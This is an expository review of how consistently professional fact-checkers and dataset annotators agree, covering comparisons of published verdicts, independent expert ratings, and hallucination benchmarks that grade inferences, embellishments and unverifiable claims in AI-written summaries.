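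Markowitz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fact-checkers agreed almost completely on "bottom-line" veracity. They searched the Post's list of false and misleading Trump statements for the 64 that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", and found only one. Since the Post had tried to catalogue every false claim Trump made, the absence of the other 63 is some evidence that it accepted them. But the search could have missed conflicts because it looked only for identical wording, while the main comparison also allowed looser matches.

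The researchers also drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random and looked for the same claims on two other sites. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of them, and Snopes had covered eight of those 21. Neither site disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a claim was true or false. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and finding no conflicts in 21 cases is compatible with a true conflict rate as high as 13%.

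### One conflict in 749

A much larger comparison seems to show that professional fact-checkers do give the same grades. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected 11,639 checks from Snopes, a site known for debunking internet rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program paired claims whose wording was similar enough, and found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims.

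The two sites gave the same rating in 521 pairs and different ratings in 228, or 30%. Merging "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False" still left 193 differences. The researchers then read all 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason for the difference.

| Reason for the difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more labels | 98 | Snopes can use "Miscaptioned", "Scam" or "Satire" |
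| Different focus | 59 | Congress gave itself a 21% pay raise: "False" from Snopes, "Mostly False" from PolitiFact |
| Not the same claim | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and PolitiFact whether only one did |
| Different dates | 13 | The rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack: "Unproven" from Snopes, "False" from PolitiFact three days later |
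| Contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship: "Mostly True" from Snopes, "Mostly False" from PolitiFact |

Even the contradiction was over what a sentence meant. Carson, a Republican politician, had written in a 2014 column that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and stripped of citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, but PolitiFact pointed out that it could include any American.

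The figure of one in 749 therefore counts only the differences that the researchers could not explain in some other way, but an explained difference can still be a difference in grading. In the pay-raise example, both sites knew that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact made some allowance for an increase in lawmakers' office budgets. The choice between "False" and "Mostly False" depends on how much allowance a fact-checker makes, and the environmental award raised the same question.

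A fairer count would exclude the 57 pairs that were not about the same claim and the 98 in which the sites had different labels to choose from. The ratings differ in 73 of the remaining 594 pairs, or 12%.

Even 12% may be too low, because the researchers checked the matching by hand only where the ratings differed. They found that a quarter of those 228 pairs were of two different claims. In an earlier test on Lim's hand-labelled statements, a quarter of the program's matches were also wrong. If the same is true of the 521 agreeing pairs, about 130 of them are of different claims. Without those, the share of differing ratings would be about 16%.

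Fact-checkers are especially likely to focus on different things when a statement contains several claims. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks and found that 279 (33%) gave one rating to a statement that made more than one claim. In their example, a politician calls an opponent an ex-convict and an immigrant. If only one of these is true, a fact-checker could choose "Half True" or base the rating on the more damaging part. Another 92 checks rated claims that Nieminen and Sankari considered uncheckable, such as predictions and vague statements. They did not compare PolitiFact with other outlets, so compound and vague statements are only a plausible source of disagreement.

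### Fact-checkers working alone

Published verdicts are hard to compare because fact-checkers don't write them for that purpose. Allen and colleagues avoided this problem by hiring three fact-checkers from a freelancing site and giving them the same 207 news articles. Together, the three had logged more than 2,000 hours of fact-checking work. Facebook had supplied the articles using an automated process that favoured civic and health topics, widely shared stories, and content its models predicted to be false or misleading.

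The fact-checkers read each article, researched what they took to be its central claim, and labelled it true, misleading, false or "not sure". For the first 20 articles, the researchers gave them feedback and had them discuss any large disagreements, which turned out to be "real, reasoned disagreements, rather than misunderstandings or sloppiness". The fact-checkers then graded the rest without communicating.

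All three fact-checkers chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

They also rated each article on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, reliability and lack of bias. The mean correlation between fact-checkers' average ratings of each article was 0.62 (0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones). Agreement between published verdicts also varies by topic. A 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser, summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

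Like the three freelancers, the four professional journalists in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) disagreed. They had just completed a prestigious fellowship, and the mean correlation between their ratings of the same articles was 0.67. The paper used their level of agreement as a benchmark for ordinary people. When ordinary people searched for evidence or read evidence that others had found, they agreed on the most extreme ratings for many more articles and used the middle of the scale less. Some middling grades may therefore reflect a lack of research, but the journalists disagreed even after doing their research.

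Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, got a similar result with different fact-checkers. They were studying whether searching the web helps people judge the news, and needed labels for articles published only a day or two earlier. They hired professionals from leading national media organisations, usually five per article, to label each one "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". Agreement between the fact-checkers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42.

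Unlike Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers, these fact-checkers did not have to distinguish false claims from misleading ones, yet their kappa was hardly any higher. The articles and the fact-checkers were different, so this isn't a clean test of merging the two labels, but it gives no sign that merging them would raise agreement much.

The disagreement affected the study's results. Aslett and colleagues treated the most common label as the correct one, and found that searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. They then repeated the analysis with only the articles whose label would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction, but on the main measure it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies. This may be partly because dropping articles shrinks the sample.

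Agreement can be low even when raters choose between only two labels. *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for news reporting by AI systems, asked experts to verify claims as true or false. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 on one set of claims and 0.39 on another, and more senior experts had to settle the final labels. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could read the same government statements and reasonably disagree about whether "most states" had said this. If nearly all the claims were true, the prevalence effect would have lowered alpha, but the example shows that some of the disagreement was about substance.

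### Why published verdicts look more consistent

Much of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of study comes from how they count agreement. Three people are less likely to all agree than two. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, all three fact-checkers agreed on 49.3% of the articles, and exactly two agreed on another 42.0%. Two of the three picked at random would therefore agree on 49.3% of the articles plus a third of the 42.0%, or about 63%. This is close to the 64% of Lim's statements on which PolitiFact and the Post agreed.

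| Study | What the fact-checkers graded | Same grade, any two | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Published verdicts* | | | |
| Lim | 77 campaign statements | 64% | Kappa 0.47 or 0.52 |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 109 Trump statements | Not reported | Correlation 0.45 |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 paired claims | 70% | One contradiction |
| *Independent ratings* | | | |
| Allen and colleagues | 207 articles | 63% | Kappa 0.38, correlation 0.62 |
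| Aslett and colleagues | New articles, usually five fact-checkers each | Not reported | Kappa 0.42 |
| *NewsBench* | Claims, true or false | Not reported | Alpha 0.39 and 0.47 |

Published verdicts are not clearly more consistent than independent ones on the exact grade. Kappa is somewhat higher in Lim's comparison of published verdicts, but the studies used different labels and a different mix of true and false items, and both affect kappa. The difference is larger on whether a claim is true or false, where outlets hardly ever seem to contradict each other and experts who work alone sometimes do.

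Selection probably explains a good deal of this. Published verdicts can be compared only when two outlets check the same claim, which is most likely when the claim is prominent and looks wrong. FactCheck.org typically stops working on a claim once it appears to be true, so many true claims never get a published verdict. Only 11% of the PolitiFact checks in Lee and colleagues' data ended in "True" or "Mostly True". Fact-checkers hired for a study, by contrast, have to grade whatever the researchers send them. In Aslett and colleagues' first study, which used popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sources, the label fact-checkers chose most often was "true" for 102 articles, "false or misleading" for 37 and "could not determine" for 16.

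Matching removes another source of disagreement. Before researchers can compare two published checks, they have to establish that both are about the same claim. If PolitiFact and the Post check different claims from one speech, they leave the pair out. The hired fact-checkers, by contrast, received whole articles and each decided what the central claim was, so two of them could give different labels because they had checked different claims. Poor matching makes outlets look less consistent than they are, as the two Capitol riot claims show.

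A published verdict is also usually the work of more than one person. Lee and colleagues note that most checks name a single author, but a team often helps to choose the topic, do the research and write the article. Colleagues can catch one person's unusual reading before publication. The independent ratings collected by Allen and colleagues suggest how much a group can help. The mean correlation between individuals was 0.62 in one panel and 0.67 in the other, but the two panels' average ratings correlated at 0.81.

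Finally, fact-checkers can read each other's work. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the earlier check by Snopes but reached a different verdict, which shows that outlets consult each other but not that they copy. Still, an outlet that knows a rival's verdict and evidence is no longer an independent rater, and the comparisons of published verdicts do not measure how often this happens. Aslett and colleagues largely ruled this out by having their fact-checkers grade articles within about a day of selecting them, when other organisations had rarely had time to publish a verdict.

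## Can raters tell an inference from an embellishment?

Professional fact-checkers disagree most about statements in the middle of the scale. In a scheme for grading unsupported claims, the middle contains the boundary between an inference, which follows from the source, and an embellishment, which does not. Several research teams have asked annotators to apply some version of this boundary, but the most careful team does not report how often independent raters agree on it. The closest available agreement figures are mostly low, or were measured after the raters had discussed their answers.

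Inferences are hard to tell from embellishments because whether a claim follows from a source depends on what the reader already knows. According to a news article, the golfer Jack Nicklaus set an age record in 1963 as the youngest wearer of a green jacket, and by 1986 he had six of them. An AI-written summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call this an inference, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but a reader who doesn't know the custom would call it an embellishment.

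### VeriGray's definitions

Ding and colleagues use the green jacket as the leading example for VeriGray, their dataset of graded summary sentences. In their definitions, D is the source, s is a summary sentence, E is outside knowledge about the world, and D ⊨ s means that D logically implies s. E does not include knowledge of language, so annotators can always use that knowledge. Ding and colleagues also assume that D and E do not conflict.

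| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation and state in s has an equivalent in D | Source and summary both report the opening of a jet's black box in Moscow on Friday |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but not explicitly | The source says that the 2007 athletics championships were "also awarded without a bidding process", and the summary says that this is not the first time |
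| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D and E together imply s | The green jacket |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s and D ⊭ ¬s, and D and E together do not imply s | The summary says that a golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one, but the record was for five by all players in a day |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The summary credits the fighter Conor McGregor with an eighth title defence that was really the opponent's |

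Annotators apply these definitions using a decision tree. A sentence with no factual content, such as "would you like to learn more?", gets a separate "no fact" label. If the source implies the sentence, the annotator decides whether the support is explicit or implicit. If it doesn't, the annotator checks whether the source contradicts the sentence and whether outside knowledge would supply the missing support.

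The annotator takes a sentence with two possible meanings through the tree once for each meaning. If the results differ, the annotator labels the sentence "ambiguous" and keeps both grades. In one summary, a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

The definitions are precise, but they depend on a distinction between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world that can be hard to draw. Ding and colleagues treat the meaning of the green jacket as world knowledge. A golf fan could argue that "green jacket" is another name for a Masters title, so understanding it only takes knowledge of language and the summary is implicitly supported. The same problem arises with "the pump worked twice", which relies on the unstated assumption that not failing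 means working. That assumption could be a fact about pumps or part of what "fail" means.

The out-dependent grade doesn't separate inferences from true embellishments, because a claim can get this grade from outside knowledge alone, without any support from the source. If the summary had correctly added the name of Nicklaus's home state, that sentence would be out-dependent too, even though the article gives no basis for inferring it.

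### How the annotators worked

VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by models including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI graded the sentences. Before starting, they studied standard examples and passed a quiz on difficult cases. The annotation software highlighted passages in the source that seemed relevant and rejected any final grade that did not match the annotator's answers to the intermediate questions.

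For each out-dependent sentence, the annotators had to link to reliable web pages that confirmed it. This makes the grade depend less on what annotators already know, since someone who knows nothing about golf can look up the green jacket, but more on how well they search. A true addition that nobody manages to confirm is graded "fabricated", the same as one that is made up.

The resulting grades were:

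| Grade | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Fabricated | 12% |
| Out-dependent | 9% |
| Contradicting | About 3% |
| Ambiguous | Under 1% |

Ding and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed before seeing each other's work. As with HalluTruthQA-4K, the second annotator reviewed each existing grade instead of grading independently.

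Five language models then checked the grades, and the annotators rechecked any grade that a model disagreed with. This check left out the sentences labelled out-dependent or ambiguous, where a second opinion would have been most informative. The annotators also missed some errors at first, since Ding and colleagues thank a colleague for correcting "dozens of annotation errors".

Even an overall kappa could have hidden weak agreement on the difficult distinctions, as it did in the invented table of 100 claims. About a third of the sentences are implicitly supported, out-dependent or fabricated. Suppose two annotators agreed on which sentences these were and graded all the others identically, but assigned these three grades at random, each as often as it actually occurs. Their kappa would still be about 0.62, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

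### FaithBench's grey grades

The source documents in VeriGray came from an earlier dataset that does report agreement. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had 11 annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, mark problems in 660 summaries by ten language models. They deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Annotators gave each problem one of three labels:

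- *Benign* means clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- *Questionable* means not clearly a hallucination, so that the label "may differ depending on whom you ask".
- *Unwanted* means clearly a hallucination and not benign.

FaithBench's "benign" category combines claims that VeriGray separates. "The pump worked twice" is supported by logic, so FaithBench could label it a benign hallucination, while VeriGray would probably label it implicitly supported. Maynez and colleagues would not have counted it as a hallucination.

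To calculate agreement, Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that an annotator had used in it. From best to worst, the labels were consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha for three groupings.

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent / unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign / unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign / questionable / unwanted | 0.58 |

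Agreement falls as the comparison includes more of the grey area. None of the groupings separates benign from consistent, so there is no figure for how well annotators agree on whether a summary contains a welcome addition or no addition. Bao and colleagues say only that agreement on the two grey labels is low and that the field needs a better set of categories. Using each summary's worst label may also hide disagreement, because two annotators who object to different phrases in a summary can still both call it unwanted.

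These figures also seem to describe the labels after discussion. When the annotators first worked alone, their agreement could be as low as 0, no better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements, and agreement rose considerably, though they could keep any label they were confident in. Some of the early disagreement probably arose because one annotator had overlooked an error, which Bao and colleagues say even experienced people do.

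In a pilot, many of the sports articles used European sports terminology that the annotators did not know, so the researchers removed the affected samples, though they kept the article about Nicklaus. Removing these samples makes annotation easier, but it also removes some of the cases where readers would disagree about what follows from the source.

Ding and colleagues criticise "benign" and "questionable" as too vague to apply consistently, and they regraded four FaithBench sentences to illustrate this.

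| Claim in the summary | FaithBench annotators | VeriGray grade |
|---|---|---|
| A Booker Prize shortlist is from 2014 (the source says only that it is the prize's 46th year) | All: consistent | Out-dependent |
| Turkey says that a jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace (the source says "its airspace") | All: unwanted | Ambiguous |
| A factory's last explosion was in July 2013 (the source mentions an explosion then, but not whether it was the last) | Two of three: questionable | Out-dependent |
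| A golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one | One of four: benign; two of four: questionable | Fabricated |

Ding and colleagues picked these cases as bad examples, so the cases don't show how common such problems are, and they don't all show the same problem. The FaithBench annotators were unanimous about the Booker Prize and the jet, so vague definitions did not make them disagree there. If VeriGray's grades are right, those annotators all made the same mistake, which measuring agreement could not detect. The golfer's record fits the criticism better, because the annotators used both grey labels for a claim that misreads the source.

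### Evident and subtle additions

In an older dataset, *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to capture the difference by grading how obvious an addition was. Annotators marked problems in nearly 18,000 texts that six language models had written from supplied sources. An *evident* addition is a made-up detail, while a *subtle* one extends the source with "inferred details, insights, or sentiments".

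Niu and colleagues give two examples of subtle additions. In one, a recipe said to stir in onions, and a model wrote "cooked onions". In the other, a customer had praised a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the model wrote that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The second example is harder to understand because the times look made up. The claim that another restaurant offers delivery, when the data mention only takeout, counts as evident.

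Two annotators graded each text independently. They agreed on 91.8% of the texts and 78.8% of the marked passages, but Niu and colleagues did not correct these figures for chance or break them down by grade. About 43% of the texts contained a hallucination, so 91.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.83. That is high, but it measures agreement only on whether a text contained any hallucination.

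Niu and colleagues recorded whether a passage might be true separately from how obvious the hallucination was. They tagged 13.5% of the marked passages as possibly true but absent from the source, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. They still counted these as hallucinations, because models often get such details wrong and their built-in knowledge can be out of date.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that new annotators marked 865 passages as problematic in 408 of the same texts, where the original annotators had marked 86. If the new labels are right, the original annotators agreed with each other partly because they had overlooked the same problems. The new annotators may also have applied a stricter standard.

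Yu and colleagues regraded a larger set of 2,675 texts themselves. A language model flagged the texts where its grades differed from the original labels. Two of the researchers reviewed those texts independently, then settled their differences by discussion. They report that fewer than 0.5% of these cases remained in dispute, but not how many the two reviewers disagreed on before the discussion.

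Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 newly marked passages by type and called 621 of them (17.5%) "inference stated as fact". For example, an article on whether a student fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation said that the fraternity would need to establish damages, and the model wrote that it "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". A larger group, 1,367 passages (38.6%), contained unsupported generalisations. One source called Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the model called it "a common route". Many readers would probably accept that as an inference, since people tend to take the easiest route, but the study counts it as baseless.

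Researchers still use the original grades. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tests a new detector on them and reports that the detector found 82.9% of the text in subtle additions and 75.8% of the text in evident ones. Subtle additions aren't necessarily easier to find, because most of them were in answers to questions, where the detector did well on both grades. In summaries, it found only 37.7% of the subtle text and 50.1% of the evident text.

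### Planted and natural errors

Agreement can be much higher when researchers plant the errors. For *Halluverse-M³*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert one error into each of a set of correct answers and summaries. The model swapped a name, changed a relationship such as the order of events, or added an unsupported statement. Two native speakers per language saw the original and edited texts together and named the type of error, without knowing which type the model had been told to insert. Their average kappa was 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi.

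These annotators had an easier task than someone checking an ordinary summary. They could compare the two versions to find the change, and then only had to classify it. They did not have to decide whether a new statement followed from the original. The formal definition that Abdaljalil and colleagues use counts any proposition that the original does not express as a hallucination, even if it is a sound inference. A kappa of 0.83 therefore shows that people can tell a swapped name from an added statement, but it is little evidence that they can tell an inference from an embellishment.

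Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used real conversations between people and chatbots. They argue that planted errors inevitably differ from those that arise in normal use. Three trained annotators independently judged 200 conversations, each with two questions and two answers. Their Fleiss' kappa on whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.591, well below the English figure in Halluverse-M³, even though they had only two labels to choose from.

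The prevalence effect explains little of the gap. About 31% of the answers in the full dataset contained hallucinations, and under the simple error model used earlier, an even split would raise kappa only to about 0.63. But the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to planting. Ren and colleagues' annotators had no correct version to compare with, and they judged mistakes in fact and reasoning as well as answers that ignored the question. To isolate the effect of planting, the same annotators would have to grade planted and unplanted errors against the same sort of source.

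### Inferences in medical notes

The same problem arises in medicine, because doctors routinely draw conclusions that a source leaves unstated. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a language model summarised 31 phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Two doctors in training rated each summary on eight qualities, including whether it was free of hallucinations, defined as information the rater could not verify in the recording.

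The doctors marked the model down for inferences they considered medically reasonable. In one call, the speakers mentioned a patient's confusion and history of liver cirrhosis, and the summary named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. In others, the model inferred from vital signs or a pale appearance whether a patient's circulation was stable. Its instructions had asked for this information, but the callers had not stated it outright, so the doctors called the inference a hallucination. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that future studies rate fabrications and valid inferences separately.

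The two doctors' ratings matched 62% of the time, and the average weighted kappa was only 0.19. These figures cover all eight qualities, so they don't show how far the doctors agreed about hallucinations. The kappa may also exaggerate their disagreement, because the average rating was 4.6 out of 5 and kappa tends to be low when most ratings are similar (the prevalence effect). But in the five summaries that divided the doctors most, hallucinations were among the three qualities with the largest differences in ratings.

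*Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,190 phrases from ten hospital discharge reports, some written by people and some by GPT-5.2. It used separate grades of the kind that Wrenn and colleagues recommend. Of the phrases, 71.3% had explicit support in the patient's notes, 19.7% were deductions that a clinician could reasonably make, and 9.0% were hallucinations. So 9% of the phrases were unsupported if deductions are acceptable, and 29% if they are not.

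The choice matters even more for the comparison between human and AI authors. Hallucinations made up 22.6% of the phrases in the human reports and 1.4% in the AI reports written with the best-performing set of instructions, a ratio of about 16 to 1. With deductions included, the shares are 33.7% and 26.6%. The sample is very small, with only two human reports. Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues also give no agreement figure for these grades. Their kappa of 0.354 is for ratings of the reports' overall quality, so we don't know how reliably the raters distinguished deductions from hallucinations.

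### Quotation errors in medical journals

Journal articles make claims and cite other papers as evidence, and researchers have spent four decades checking whether the cited papers support them. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way, with major errors in 8.0% and minor errors in 7.8%. (They use "quotation" for any claim attributed to a source, including paraphrases.)

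A major error seriously misrepresents the source. For example, one article made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, but cited papers that did not mention the condition. A minor error is a discrepancy that does not invalidate the main claim, such as when an article referred to "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Seven of the 46 studies reported agreement between raters, with an average kappa of 0.73 (range 0.61 to 0.96). These are good results for natural errors, and Baethge and Jergas say that checking a quotation is often straightforward. But they add that agreement may be better for major errors than for minor ones.

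An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), suggests how large that difference might be. The average kappa was 0.76 across the studies that reported one. Only Reddy and colleagues gave separate figures for major and minor errors, and their kappa for minor errors was 0.26. Jergas and Baethge take this as a sign that personal judgement affects how many minor errors a study finds.

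The prevalence effect alone probably doesn't explain why raters would agree less on minor errors, because major errors are about as uncommon across the studies. Still, this is a single study of 255 references in surgical journals.

The distinction between major and minor errors measures how badly a claim misrepresents its source, so it doesn't separate inferences from embellishments either. An invented claim and a contradicted one can both be major errors. Raters in these studies generally decided in advance to accept reasonable inferences. In their earlier work, for example, Jergas and Baethge accepted a sentence saying that psychiatrists had long debated a topic if the cited papers were examples of the debate, even though none of them stated that the debate was long-running.

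## Can raters tell an unverifiable claim from a false one?

When raters have separate grades for unverifiable and false claims, two of them typically choose the same grade for 70 to 80% of claims. But this agreement depends on how raters search as well as how they judge, because finding one more document can change a claim's grade from unverifiable to false.

### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

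The word covers three situations, which claims about the pump can illustrate.

- "The pump has a beautiful design" is an *opinion*. It states no fact, so there is nothing to check.
- "The team was privately disappointed" is *unknowable*, at least if nobody on the team ever told anyone. It states a fact, but no rater could find out whether it is true.
- "The team tested the pump under heavy load" is *unsettled*. The note doesn't mention the load, but other evidence might.

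Whether a claim is unsettled depends on who is rating it. Suppose one rater has only the note, another also has the team's log, and the log records a light load in every test. The rater with only the note should call the heavy-load claim unverifiable, and the rater with the log should call it false. They disagree, and neither has made a mistake. The same thing can happen if both may consult the log but one has three minutes for each claim and the other has an hour. (VeriGray's "out-dependent" claims are also unsettled by the source alone, and outside evidence then supports them.)

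### Is there a claim to check?

Raters also disagree about which sentences contain a factual claim, which they have to decide before they can grade anything. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators decide whether each of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a claim that evidence could show to be true or false. All three knew the field, and one had co-written the paper, but their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.44 in the first practice round. After they discussed their disagreements, alpha reached 0.72 in the final round. It was 0.86 for labels that the annotators were highly confident in.

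The task is difficult partly because one sentence can mix facts with opinions. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two facts, plus the opinion that the flag is iconic. In other sentences, it is unclear who is expressing the opinion. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John emphasised the support he had received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". That phrase is a checkable report of what John said if he made the point about mentorship himself, but an unverifiable interpretation if the writer added it.

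The tool Claimify uses a language model to remove unverifiable material and rewrite the rest as separate claims. It sets a sentence aside if readers would be unlikely to agree on what the sentence means. It set aside up to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model.

Careless rewriting can make a sound claim look false. Suppose a sentence says John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles, and a tool shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A rater who finds that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare might then grade the claim as false, although that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

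### How hard did the rater look?

The best-known datasets with a "not enough evidence" grade are several years old, but they show how much this grade depends on the search for evidence. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 short claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and often altering them. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", using only Wikipedia. The researchers excluded 6.6% of the claims, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", as too vague or ambiguous.

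The guidelines reserved "not enough info" for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle. Nobody can establish that in the two or three minutes the researchers advised annotators to spend on each claim, so the label must often have meant that an annotator had looked and found nothing.

Thorne and colleagues checked what the annotators had missed by asking experts to search all of Wikipedia for evidence on 1% of the claims, with no suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found 72% of the evidence the experts found. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition based on the dataset, calls the annotators' evidence "often incomplete". The organisers added further evidence to the test set after competing systems found it.

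However, missing evidence did not usually mean the label was wrong. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences of evidence, most of them film credits, though one would have been enough to support the claim. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and found only four incorrect labels.

For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) used real claims that fact-checking organisations had already examined. They discarded opinions and predictions at the start, so their "not enough evidence" grade is mostly for unsettled claims. They also added a grade for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

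Their annotators searched the web but were limited, as far as possible, to pages published before the claim. A claim can therefore be graded "not enough evidence" even if it is easy to settle today.

| | Thorne and colleagues | Schlichtkrull and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | FEVER | AVeriTeC |
| Claims | 185,445, written for the dataset | 4,568, from 50 fact-checking organisations |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Web pages from before the claim |
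| Grades | Three | Four |
| Claims used to measure agreement | 7,506 | 100 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Raw agreement implied by kappa | About 80% | About 71% |

Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a higher kappa, 0.62, in their abstract. This is a "free-marginal" kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of grades, regardless of how often raters use each grade. They chose it because most of their claims are false, which lowers Fleiss' kappa through the prevalence effect. The choice is defensible, but only their Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 is comparable with FEVER's 0.68.

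Agreement is probably lower in AVeriTeC partly because each group of annotators had to find its own evidence on the open web. But the claims were also harder and there was an extra grade, so the difference can't all be due to the search. Thorne and colleagues compare their own 0.68 with a kappa of 0.7 from an earlier project whose annotators were given the evidence and only had to judge it. By that comparison, searching within Wikipedia reduced agreement very little.

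Even 0.50 may be an overestimate, because it comes from claims that had already passed a consistency check. One annotator gathered the evidence and chose a verdict, and another then chose a verdict from that evidence alone. If the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if they differed again, the researchers discarded the claim. About 27% of the claims in the final dataset had needed the second attempt.

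About 15% of the dataset's verdicts are "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". A typical sample of 100 claims with two verdicts each would therefore have about 30 such verdicts, and the annotators disagreed on about 29 claims. So probably either they almost never agreed on when to use those two grades, or some of their disagreements were between "supported" and "refuted".

The effect of evidence is easier to see when the same language model is tested with and without it. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports results on 500 AVeriTeC claims. Without evidence, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the human verdict on 53.2% of them, below the 61% it would have scored by always answering "refuted". A fact-checking system that used GPT-4o with a store of web articles reached 72.4%. Some of that gain may come from the system's other features.

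### When does evidence rule a claim out?

Raters with the same evidence can still disagree about whether it is strong enough to show that a claim is false. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" if they had only a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can have two citizenships. To refute the claim, annotators needed something more explicit, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship.

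They also told annotators not to use their own knowledge of the world, but this rule is hard to follow. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" can refute the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, but seeing this requires knowing that Hawaii is not part of Fiji. Even the decision about Shakira depends on knowing that dual citizenship exists.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow more reasoning from probability. In their example, someone claims that half of a group had been vaccinated by February 1, and the evidence shows that 33% had been by January 31. They let an annotator argue that such a jump in one day is unlikely. Under the cautious rule for Shakira, the same claim would probably be unsettled, because the evidence makes it unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

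The same distinction caused problems in SciHal 2025, a competition to detect errors in answers from an AI research assistant. Competitors had to label claims as entailed by a scientific reference, contradicted by it or unverifiable. A second task had eight labels, including "related but unverifiable", "unrelated and unverifiable", "numeric error" and "opposite meaning". The human annotators were subject experts who had detailed definitions, a decision tree and a trial phase.

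Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, describe the system that won the three-label task. In the data, they found very similar claims with different labels, most often "unverifiable" for one and "contradiction" for another. When a claim contained information missing from the reference, the experts sometimes labeled it "unverifiable" and sometimes "contradiction", even when their written justifications were almost identical. The experts were also inconsistent about whether a claim counted as entailed when the reference only implied it.

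Such problems are overrepresented in the test set because it contains only claims on which an expert and a language model first disagreed. Further experts then settled the labels. Schopf and colleagues report no kappa, so the competition shows how careful experts can be inconsistent, but not how often they are.

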